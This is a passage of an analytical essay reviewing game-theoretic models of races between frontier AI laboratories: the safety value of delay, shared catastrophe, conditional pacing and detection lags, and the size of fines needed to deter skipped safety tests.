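Delay is also a safeguard, because it gives safety research time to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a month's delay must improve safety before a racing laboratory will accept it. Most of the inputs in this single-author working paper are illustrative assumptions.

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends a fixed 5 percent of its computing power on safety research, chooses how much to spend on making AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. If any laboratory causes a catastrophe, all of them lose everything. Otherwise, they compete for a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win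 it.

Gan measures danger by the *hazard*, the monthly rate of catastrophe given that none has occurred yet. Summing the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e here is the mathematical constant, so an H of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 75 percent. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. If V is 1 percent, the month lowers H by 0.01.

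Suppose three laboratories are tied and one of them considers waiting a month. Waiting would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because money that comes later is worth less. It would also lower the laboratory's chance of winning the prize by a twentieth, from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. Because the prize makes up half of the value at stake, this would reduce the expected payoff by another 2.5 percent, for a total loss of 2.75 percent.

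In return, the industry becomes safer, but only one of its three laboratories has slowed down, so the cumulative hazard falls by only V/3. The laboratory will wait if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, and V must therefore be at least 8.25 percent. Gan rounds this to 8.3. For any number of laboratories, the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The parameter κ measures the effect of a head start. Each month ahead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a one-year lead by about 2.5.

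Now suppose that a common rule makes all three laboratories wait. Nobody gains or loses ground, so the only cost is the 0.25 percent from discounting, and the hazard falls by the full V. The laboratories as a group should accept the month whenever

V ≥ r.

Under the common rule, taking a month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent, but for a racing laboratory the reduction must be 33 times as large.

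| | Computing power used to improve AI | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69-month rule nearly halts capability research. AI still improves in Gan's model because total computing power is assumed to double every six months, so even a tiny share eventually becomes large. Gan chooses this rule to maximise the laboratories' combined payoff. That payoff excludes what customers would lose by waiting four more years for better AI and the damage a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

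In the model, delay helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. A slower laboratory reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at that level, exposed to whatever danger remains. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a delay, the delay would only lengthen this exposure, and neither a racing laboratory nor the industry as a whole would want it.

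In Gan's calculations, laboratories respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which offsets part of its benefit. Making the research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept to the same speed. Instead, they raise the share of computing power that they spend on capability from 50 to 61 percent, and the probability falls only to 66 percent.

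### One laboratory slowing down alone

Anthropic's postponement of training by at least six weeks gives a sense of scale. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so with κ at 0.075, a delay of that length multiplies a laboratory's odds against each rival by e^(−0.075 × 1.38), or about 0.90. If the laboratory was level with two rivals before the delay, its chance of winning the prize becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 1 + 1) ≈ 31.1 percent,

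compared with 33.3 percent if it had not waited.

With Gan's other inputs, a laboratory waiting alone would accept the loss of about two percentage points only if the six-week delay raised everyone's chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25 to at least about 26 percent. It would therefore turn down a delay that saved the whole industry, itself included, from catastrophe in one case out of 200. If all three laboratories waited, a rise from 25 to 25.1 percent would be enough. These figures describe an imagined takeoff period and do not estimate what Anthropic gave up.

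Gan also examines a much stronger restraint, in which one laboratory adopts the near-halt that would be best for all three. Its rivals slow down, but only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas the same limit on all three laboratories would reduce it to 6 percent. One laboratory acting alone therefore achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. If it adopts a milder limit, cutting its share to 10 percent, it achieves 30 percent of the reduction from a common rule at that level.

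In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm credibly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Gan finds that the response to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory is worth without it, and speed up if it is less. Gan's main example lies exactly on the boundary, where a small amount of restraint by one laboratory has no effect on the others. Restraint by one developer has some value in both models, but a developer cannot count on its rivals to follow.

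A voluntary promise by all three would be unstable in Gan's model because each could still improve its odds by breaking it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, does not even limit speed.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points of Gan's 8.3 percent hurdle. The externality adds 0.5, because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, and the contest for the prize adds the remaining 7.5. The contest accounts for nearly all of the hurdle in this breakdown, but Gan gets a different result by removing one cause at a time.

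Without the contest, a laboratory would still ignore two thirds of the hazard from its own research. It would accept a month's delay if V was at least 0.75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If the contest remained but each laboratory counted all of the hazard from its own research, the minimum V would be 2.75 percent and the probability 33 percent. With both causes present, the minimum V is 8.3 percent and the probability 75 percent. The second and third premises strengthen each other because ignoring two thirds of the hazard triples the weight of every private reason to hurry, including the prize. In the model, immediate publication of every laboratory's findings would remove both causes, since nobody could get ahead.

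The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest therefore depends on which cause is removed first. It also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff would be. The table shows how much of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule disappears when the contest is removed.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
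| Contest removed after the externality | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

On average, the contest for the lead is the more important cause if the risk is 75 percent, while the externality matters more if it is 25 percent. A regulator that accepted the higher figure would have more reason to make a lead less valuable, and one that accepted the lower figure would have more reason to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

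The calculation also starts from the behavior it is meant to explain. Gan assumes that racing laboratories spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chooses κ to make this an equilibrium. The result shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, given the other assumptions, but it is not evidence that the contest is that strong. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which based them on its own judgement.

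The model fails for some plausible inputs. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes laboratories choose the assumed 50 percent share, because discounting and the externality alone already push them past it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent, but argues that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. That argument is reasonable but hard to check. The 50 percent share also stops being an equilibrium if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. With κ held at 0.075, the laboratories then race even faster.

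### If a disaster would ruin the winner too

A developer has a selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe, which would destroy the prize along with everything else. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher reports that students often ask why anyone is still building AI once they grasp the argument that it could end humanity. *The Manhattan Trap* bases its case for cooperation between states on the same self-interest in avoiding catastrophe.

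All three race models already assume that a disaster would hurt every developer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone gets a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which is why a leader with a long lead is careful. A catastrophe also hits every firm in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model and wipes out every laboratory's payoff in Gan's. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster also ends both firms' profits, but the firms may still race if the risk is low.

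Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and claims that the size of the disaster makes no difference. Two players must each decide whether to deploy AGI. The following example uses invented figures with Tan's equations. Deployment costs 10, and there is an 80 percent chance that the AGI works and is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each player 1,000.

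The player that deploys first can expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130.

The player that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize but still faces the disaster, so it can expect

−0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Both outcomes are terrible, but going first is better by 70 points. If the disaster cost 2,000, the figures would be −330 and −400, and the gap would still be 70 because the disaster appears in both calculations and cancels out. A player would want to go first whenever the AGI was worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 262.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens it by raising the upper limit without changing the lower one.

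The incentive to deploy first is stronger if each player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a player believes that its AGI has an 85 percent chance of working and its rival's has an 80 percent chance. Going first then appears to lower the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. That reduction is worth 50 to the player, which is more than the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even if the AGI had no commercial value. In this situation, a greater fear of disaster makes the player hurry more. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. A developer would be right to go first if it was in fact safer and its rival was about to deploy. But two rivals cannot each be safer than the other, and if both believe they are, both will deploy with less safety research than they could have completed.

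Tan's conclusion depends on assuming that the rival will certainly deploy. If neither player deployed, each would get 0, which is much better than the −130 from going first. If the rival deploys with probability p when the first player waits, waiting has an expected payoff of −200p, so going first is better only if p is above 65 percent. If the loss from the disaster were 2,000, p would have to be above 82.5 percent. A larger disaster therefore does encourage restraint as long as there is some doubt about what the rival will do, as in the assurance game.

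The economists Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that they describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas a developer already racing must take its rival's acceleration as given. Tan's claim is about what developers believe, so mathematics cannot settle it. A developer that has watched its competitors postpone training or cancel a release has some reason to think the probability that a rival will accelerate is below 100 percent.

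Fear of a shared disaster influenced one earlier race. Some physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Polborn cites the memoir of Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, who at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. He later decided to stop if the chance was above about three in a million. Calculations put the chance slightly lower, and the project went on. Compton's limit was extremely strict given that he set it during a war against a rival that might also build the bomb, so the prospect of a shared disaster can deter people. But Polborn calls the precision of the estimate a fantasy, and people who want to continue may find it easy to produce a reassuring number.

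### If second place is worth having

Tan also assumes that the winner gets all of the AGI's value. If the player in second place received a share, it would lose less by waiting. In the example with an AGI worth 100, that share would have to be about 44 percent for the player to be as happy to follow as to lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* considers one way to arrange such sharing, in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits.

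Gan's model assumes a much weaker contest, in which a laboratory that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals wins the prize with a probability of only 55 percent, perhaps because customers can switch to a later product. The result is still sensitive to κ, which measures how much a head start matters. If κ is half as large, racing laboratories spend 8 percent of their computing power on capability, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If κ is twice as large, they spend as much on capability as the model allows, and the probability rises to 81 percent. Polborn also finds that when a technological advantage is almost certain to decide the contest, players drop nearly all restrictions, even for a prize that is tiny compared with the catastrophe.

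An early developer has several ways to keep its lead. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that a company with more users collects more data for improving its model. A company with the best internal model can also use it to speed up its own research, and customers may be reluctant to leave an AI agent that has learned their habits. The research advantage could matter most, since it would extend the company's lead. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would let a developer dominate the losers completely. Leads may also be short, given that Anthropic could overtake Google in November 2026.

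Choi and colleagues model how a first-mover advantage affects safety. Two firms each have an AI that may be unsafe. A firm can release it now and gain a larger share of the market, or test it privately and release it later. An unsafe release harms the public, and the firm pays for only part of the damage. A release also reveals whether the product is safe, and because the firms' technologies are similar, each can learn from the other's release.

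A premature release by both firms is more likely when the first-mover advantage is larger or their technologies are more similar. Similarity matters because similar products are more likely to both be safe, and an early release is most valuable when the rival's product will also turn out to be safe. Otherwise there would be no competitor to beat. The firms may also rush only because each expects the other to, in which case both releasing early and both waiting can be equilibria.

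Competition has the opposite effect when the risk is higher. Each firm would then like its rival to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, so fewer firms release early than would be best for their joint profits. At a still higher risk, neither firm releases early, whether or not they compete. This contradicts Tan's claim that danger never slows a race. The results differ because Choi and colleagues let a firm withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, so a cautious rival survives the first firm's mistake and learns from it. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

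## When rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

The argument's fifth premise is that one developer's restraint does not stop its rivals. In Gan's model, a laboratory that holds back alone does much less good than a common rule would. But a developer can also slow down on the condition that its rivals do the same, and speed up again if they refuse. If the rivals know this, the prospect of a renewed race may restrain them as a fine would, even with no authority to impose one.

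Some heads of AI companies say they would like such a bargain. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so." Dario Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and asks why coordination is so hard when both sides appear to want it.

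### A race in which firms choose their speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists model a pair of firms that can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (as fast as it can go), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed rate, g, which raises the *safety threshold*, the highest level of capability that is safe. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. If it goes above, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The firms are racing if both advance at speed 1 and pacing if both advance along the threshold at speed g.

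A firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB).

The parameter α measures how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β measures how quickly its rival's progress lowers that profit. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the firms' only reason to slow down is the danger to their own profits, and they ignore the harm to everyone else.

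One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, the discount rate r at 3 and g at one half. Suppose also that the hazard, λ, is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is above the threshold, which means a 59 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time. The paper does not work through this constant-hazard case, but its equations give the results. Starting from the threshold, two firms that pace forever each get

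1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.400,

and two firms that race forever each get

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / 2.9 ≈ 0.345.

These are total discounted profits relative to the initial rate of profit. Racing doubles the growth of profits, but the danger outweighs the gain.

If each firm had to choose one speed at the start and keep it forever, the payoffs would be as follows.

| | B paces | B races |
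|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 0.400, B gets 0.400 | A gets 0.256, B gets 0.417 |
| **A races** | A gets 0.417, B gets 0.256 | A gets 0.345, B gets 0.345 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, but the firms in the model can watch each other and respond. Suppose each firm paces as long as the other does, and races forever once either one starts racing. A firm that starts racing then faces a racing rival at once, so it gets 0.345 instead of 0.417. Since pacing together gives it 0.400, it prefers to keep pacing. The threat to race forever is credible because, at this level of danger, racing is the best response to a rival that will never slow down again.

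### Three levels of danger

Whether the threat works depends on the hazard. If the danger grows as the leader moves further above the threshold, the model is solved with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing one does. Two boundaries, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, separate the possible results. In the example they are 0.5 and 1.0.

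When both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5. If the hazard is lower than that, avoiding it is worth less to them than the growth. At a hazard of 0.4, racing together is worth 0.417 and pacing only 0.400. The threat of a race then deters neither firm, because both prefer racing. The public may still want them to slow down, and pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted some of the public's losses as their own.

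Between the two boundaries, pacing and racing are both equilibria. The firms prefer pacing but may be stuck in a race, as in the assurance game.

A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, or 1.0, because its restraint does not slow the rival. If the hazard is higher still, the leader gains by staying on the threshold for a while even if the rival never slows down. Racing in every circumstance is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

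Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, they would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.3, where previously only racing was. In Gan's model, by contrast, laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive. The results differ because Gan's laboratories accept some danger at any speed, whereas a pacing firm faces none and gives up less growth when the threshold rises faster.

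In the model, the case for restraint grows stronger as the danger increases, but only if slowing down removes the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that stays dangerous after every firm has stopped. The growth of the risk is then the only reason for firms to stop. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere makes the race longer, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

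Whether firms will slow down also depends on where they start. If the leader is already above the threshold, the firms must pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. With the example's figures and a hazard of 0.9, two tied firms prefer this pause to racing only if it would last at most about 0.12 units of time. If they have let safety fall further behind than that, they keep racing in the pacing equilibrium. Nobody knows where today's models stand relative to such a threshold, or whether a single threshold exists.

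Cooperation between firms can also be unsafe. If a firm's own progress raises its profit quickly enough to outweigh both discounting and the hazard, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds an equilibrium in which two firms take turns racing while the other waits. This pays both firms more than pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster in return for the higher profits. The firms' ability to watch and respond to each other supports this arrangement just as it supports pacing.

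### Why slowing down alone is not enough

Between the boundaries, each firm would like to move from racing to pacing, but it cannot do so by slowing down alone. If the two are level and one slows down, the other still advances the frontier at full speed, so the danger stays the same and the slower firm only loses profit. Tan relies on this cancellation.

A firm that is slightly ahead can reduce the danger for a time. In the paper's example, the leader is on the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and its rival has 0.1. If the leader paces while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Neither firm is in danger during this period, and the leader's profit stays flat because its own progress adds exactly as much as the rival's takes away.

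Whether the leader gains by slowing down depends on what the rival does next. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too and gets 0.3396 in total, less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. If the rival also slows down when it draws level, the same equations give the leader about 0.370. The leader will therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to reciprocate, and even then it has to accept losing its lead.

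Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise object to treating the rival's choice as fixed, since racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a firm's public commitment to restraint may be valuable as evidence of what it will do later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Altman, Hassabis and Musk voiced support in September 2026 for Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. But such statements are easy to make, and a firm that thought the danger low enough to justify racing could make one in the hope that its rivals would slow down.

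### Progress that stays hidden until release

A firm can respond to a rival's departure from the slower pace only after noticing it, and developers do not release an AI system as soon as they have built it. The model's last extension therefore adds a *detection lag*, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the new capability is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor danger.

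A firm that secretly starts racing gains L units of time in which its rival is still pacing. By the time the rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L. From then on both race at full speed, so the lead lasts until disaster strikes. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the payoff from breaking away is

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.4L)) / 2.4 + e^(−2.4L) / 2.9.

The first term is the profit earned while the rival still paces, and the second is the profit after the rival begins to race. The payoff rises from 0.345 with no lag towards 0.417 as the lag grows without limit. It passes 0.400, the value of pacing, when the lag L is about 0.61. If the lag were longer, at least one firm would break away and the agreement would fail. At that threshold, the lead would make the breakaway firm's profit about 36 percent higher than in a tied race.

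The next table repeats this calculation for other hazards. Like the figures above, it applies the paper's formula to a constant hazard and does not come from the paper.

| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if one races undetected forever | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.526 | None, since both prefer to race |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.27 |
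| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any lag |

When the hazard rises by half, from 0.6 to 0.9, the longest tolerable lag becomes about seven times as long. A shorter lag is therefore enough to undermine the threat of a race when the danger only just justifies pacing. These lags can't be converted into months. If the unit of time were a year, the firms would be discounting future profits at 300 percent a year, so the example shows how the lag matters but not how much delay real companies could tolerate.

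A short lag makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Two tied firms may still race in equilibrium, whatever the lag or level of hazard, because one firm slowing down alone would not change the danger.

The assumption that a hidden model is worthless and harmless is doubtful. A developer can use an internal model to speed up its own research, which makes hiding it more attractive than the formula implies. But the model can also cause an accident before anyone outside knows about it, so racing in secret is also riskier for the developer. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that companies could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator, such as the AI testing organisation METR, report on internal progress. Such access would be harder to arrange between countries, and the lag would probably be longer.

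*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If each firm could see immediately what the other does, the race would end at a definite point, because a firm that stopped there would know that its rival would see it and want to stop too. Delay weakens this reasoning because the firm that stops first falls behind, and remains in danger, until its rival finds out.

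In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm gets 10 if both stop together, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops but its rival never does. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units of time on average to reach its rival, racing forever is an equilibrium, even though stopping together is worth more than eight times as much. With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm would still prefer that the other stop first. Both may therefore keep racing past the point where they should have stopped, though not for long, because the advantage of stopping second lasts only until the news arrives.

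### When the prize is close

The threat of a renewed race assumes that rivals could still compete after one developer sped up. Neither of these models includes a point at which a developer wins outright. If a developer could win before its rivals responded, their response would not punish it. Tan makes a similar point about checks on AI research, which may slow the race during development but become unstable near the end, when one player could break out and deploy first.

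How close the end of the race is matters a great deal in an earlier group of models. *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race against each other and tend to copy strategies that earn more. At each step, a developer can follow safety precautions, which costs 1, or ignore them and move 1.5 times as fast. Two rivals share a market benefit of 4 per step in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A developer that ignores every precaution has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings, and one that ignores half of them has half that probability.

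Some developers in the population are always safe, others are always reckless, and a third group is *conditionally safe*. Conditionally safe developers follow the precautions at the first step and then copy what their rival did at the previous step, like a firm that keeps to a slower pace for as long as its rival does.

If the race lasts only 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the market benefit. A conditionally safe developer then loses to a reckless one. It takes precautions in the first step and falls half a step behind. It then drops precautions too, but the two now move at the same speed, so it never catches up and the rival takes the whole prize.

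The payoffs also determine when recklessness spreads. Two reckless developers finish in two thirds of the time that two safe ones need, so their share of the prize per step is 1.5 times as large if no disaster happens. Developers as a group are better off safe when

1 > 1.5(1 − p),

which holds if p is above 33 percent. But a strategy spreads according to how well it does against the rivals it meets. Measured as a share of the prize per step, a safe developer gets 0.5 against another safe one and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless developer gets 1.5(1 − p) against a safe rival and 0.75(1 − p) against a reckless one. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, safety does better only when

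0.5 > 2.25(1 − p),

or when p is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers would all earn more if everyone were safe, yet recklessness tends to take over. At 75 percent, the reckless make up 81 percent of the simulated population. At 90 percent, they almost disappear.

If the race lasts a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and developers care much more about the market along the way. A conditionally safe developer loses the first step to a reckless rival, but that now hardly matters. From the second step on, it moves as fast as the rival, so the rival gains no further advantage. When p is 75 percent, reckless developers make up 13 percent of the population in one of the paper's illustrations and 20 percent in another.

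This reciprocity is most useful where monitoring is weak. In the model, a reckless developer earns nothing for any step at which outsiders catch it. If outsiders seldom catch it, conditional safety does better against reckless developers than unconditional safety, because it stops a reckless rival from taking a larger share of the market throughout. If they usually catch it, staying safe is better, because the safe developer then collects the whole market benefit.

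Today's market looks more like the long race, because developers earn revenue from each release and overtake one another every few weeks. A takeoff like the one in Gan's model, with a large prize about 18 months away, could be more like the short race. Developers' beliefs about how far away the prize is may matter as much as the actual distance. Han and colleagues warn that advertising AGI as imminent could speed up the race and reduce precautions.

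These models differ from Fudenberg and Koh's in who suffers from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019), a later version of Han and colleagues' work, states that the risk falls only on the developer that ignored the precautions. A recent variant in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) applies the setback only to the winner. The models therefore leave out the externality in the argument's third premise. The rush towards a nearby prize does not depend on shifting the damage onto a rival, however. In the short race, making a disaster wipe out both players' earnings would barely change the thresholds, because a safe developer facing a reckless one already gets almost nothing.

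### More than two rivals

A threat between two firms is simple because each knows whom to watch and whom to answer. With perfect visibility, the reasoning in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms. A firm that stops knows that the remaining firms will see it stop. Each of those firms can expect the same of the others, and so on down to the last firm, which prefers to stop on its own.

Having more firms could still weaken restraint if the danger depends on how many are near the frontier. If one firm stopped, the race would then become safer for the others. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this might encourage them to race for longer.

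Han and colleagues find that more teams make recklessness more likely in the short race, since one reckless team is enough to beat all the safe ones. A calculation not in their paper extends their two-team comparison to five teams, treating every possible number of reckless rivals as equally likely. With five teams, safety spreads only when the probability of disaster exceeds about 94 percent, up from 78 percent with two. Agreements that depend on everyone's threat to race have a similar weakness. If any breach restarts the race for all, the agreement lasts only as long as the least committed firm complies.

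The pattern of competition could reduce recklessness. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) place the always safe and always reckless developers in networks where each competes only with its neighbours. The results hardly change when every developer has the same number of neighbours, but recklessness becomes much less common, in both short and long races, when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Cimpeanu and colleagues infer that regulators might improve the conduct of a whole industry by influencing a few well-connected firms. That could apply to the thousands of companies that build products on AI models, but it is less reassuring about the handful of frontier laboratories, because nearly all of them compete directly with one another.

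### A rival that doubts the danger

All of Fudenberg and Koh's results for pacing assume that the two firms agree on the hazard and the safety threshold. Experts do not agree on either. In a survey of 1,321 AI researchers cited in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the prominent researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. It also finds that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned. Pacing depends on whether the few companies at the frontier agree. These figures do not measure that, but there is little reason to expect those companies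 to be unanimous.

If, in the example with α at 2 and g at one half, one firm believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.6, both still prefer pacing to racing. But the more sceptical firm thinks it has less to lose by breaking away, so its belief determines how much secrecy the agreement can survive. The longest tolerable lag falls from 0.61 to 0.09.

If the sceptic believes the hazard is only 0.4, pacing fails. The sceptic wants to race whatever the other firm does, so a threat to race in return would not deter it. If the worried firm perceives a hazard of 0.9, its best response is to race as well, even though it expects a disaster. If it perceived a hazard above 1.0, it would slow down while it was ahead, but this would protect it only until the sceptic caught up. If it also believed that its own system was safer than the sceptic's, it would have another reason to hurry,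 which Tan calls a "saviour premium".

Two firms may also agree that the technology is dangerous but disagree about the point at which it becomes so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. A firm that sets the threshold higher could believe it was keeping to the slower pace while its rival thought it was racing. If each had promised to race forever once the other broke the agreement, an honest disagreement would be enough to end it. An embedded evaluator could report how capable a model was, but that wouldn't resolve the disagreement unless the firms had first agreed on how to measure safety.

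The simulated developers in Han and colleagues' model have no beliefs about risk, since they copy whichever strategies have done well. A developer that denies the danger would behave like one that is always reckless. In a long race, a conditionally safe rival can stop it from gaining a lasting advantage only by becoming reckless too. This protects the rival's market share but doesn't make the denier any safer. Copying is also a poor way to learn about a disaster that has not happened yet, because until then the reckless strategy appears to have no downside.

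In the second half of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model this doubt by having each firm think that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. A rival that denies the risk would look the same from outside. In the example where stopping together is worth 10, if news of a stop takes an average of 2 units of time to arrive, their formulas give three possible results.

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen between two willing firms |
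|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop together, or both may race forever |
| Above about 17% | Stopping first can pay, so racing forever becomes unlikely |

At a 50 percent chance, two willing firms would race forever in at most about 4 percent of cases. The trust required is low because the example makes racing much worse than stopping. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas would require a chance of about 38 percent to rule out certain disaster. Trust also helps only if it is justified, because if the rival is the type that never stops, disaster eventually happens in this model whatever the other firm does.

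Faster detection does not always make up for a lack of trust. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, the two can still stop together on an agreed date as long as detection is slow. When the average delay falls below about 2.3 units, a firm loses little by racing past the date until it has proof that the other has stopped. Both firms then keep racing, so neither sees the other stop, and the agreement collapses. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, because a firm that stops first can then count on a willing rival to respond quickly.

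A sceptic, unlike a crazy type, can change its mind. In the pacing example, an agreement would become possible if a firm raised its estimate of the hazard only from 0.4 to 0.6, and a serious but survivable accident might persuade it. Tan expects such "warning shots" to fail because the winner would still take everything. That objection is strong if the prize is close and goes to a single developer. But if the developers expect to compete for many years, a sceptic that took the warning seriously would have a reason to slow down, provided it could see its rivals doing the same.

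## What detection and penalties change

Threatening to restart a race or impose a fine deters a developer from omitting a safeguard only if somebody would notice the omission. The argument's fourth premise is that outsiders are unlikely to detect or penalise it. Governments can influence whether this premise holds more directly than they can for the other four, because they can order inspections and set fines.

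### How large a fine has to be

Without the developer's own share of the harm, the earlier condition for skipping a safeguard becomes

G > q × F,

where G is the developer's gain and q × F is the *expected penalty*, the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size.

Take an invented developer with a yearly turnover of $60 billion, or $5 billion a month. By skipping a month-long test, it beats a rival to market and collects 5 percent of a month's revenue that it would otherwise have lost. Its gain is $250 million. A fine of $1 million cannot deter it even if detection is certain, because the gain is 250 times as large. A fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.8 billion, and that deters the developer if

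q > 250 / 1,800 ≈ 14 percent.

The threshold depends on details that a regulator may not know. If only half of the extra revenue is profit, a 7 percent chance of the fine is enough. If the regulator takes three years to collect and the developer discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, the chance has to be about 18.5 percent.

A fixed fine matters only to small companies because, unlike a fine set as a share of turnover, it does not grow with the company. With the same 5 percent gain and certain detection, a $1 million fine would deter a developer only if its yearly turnover was below $240 million. California and Illinois apply their $1 million penalties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so in this example the fine would deter none of the companies that could face it.

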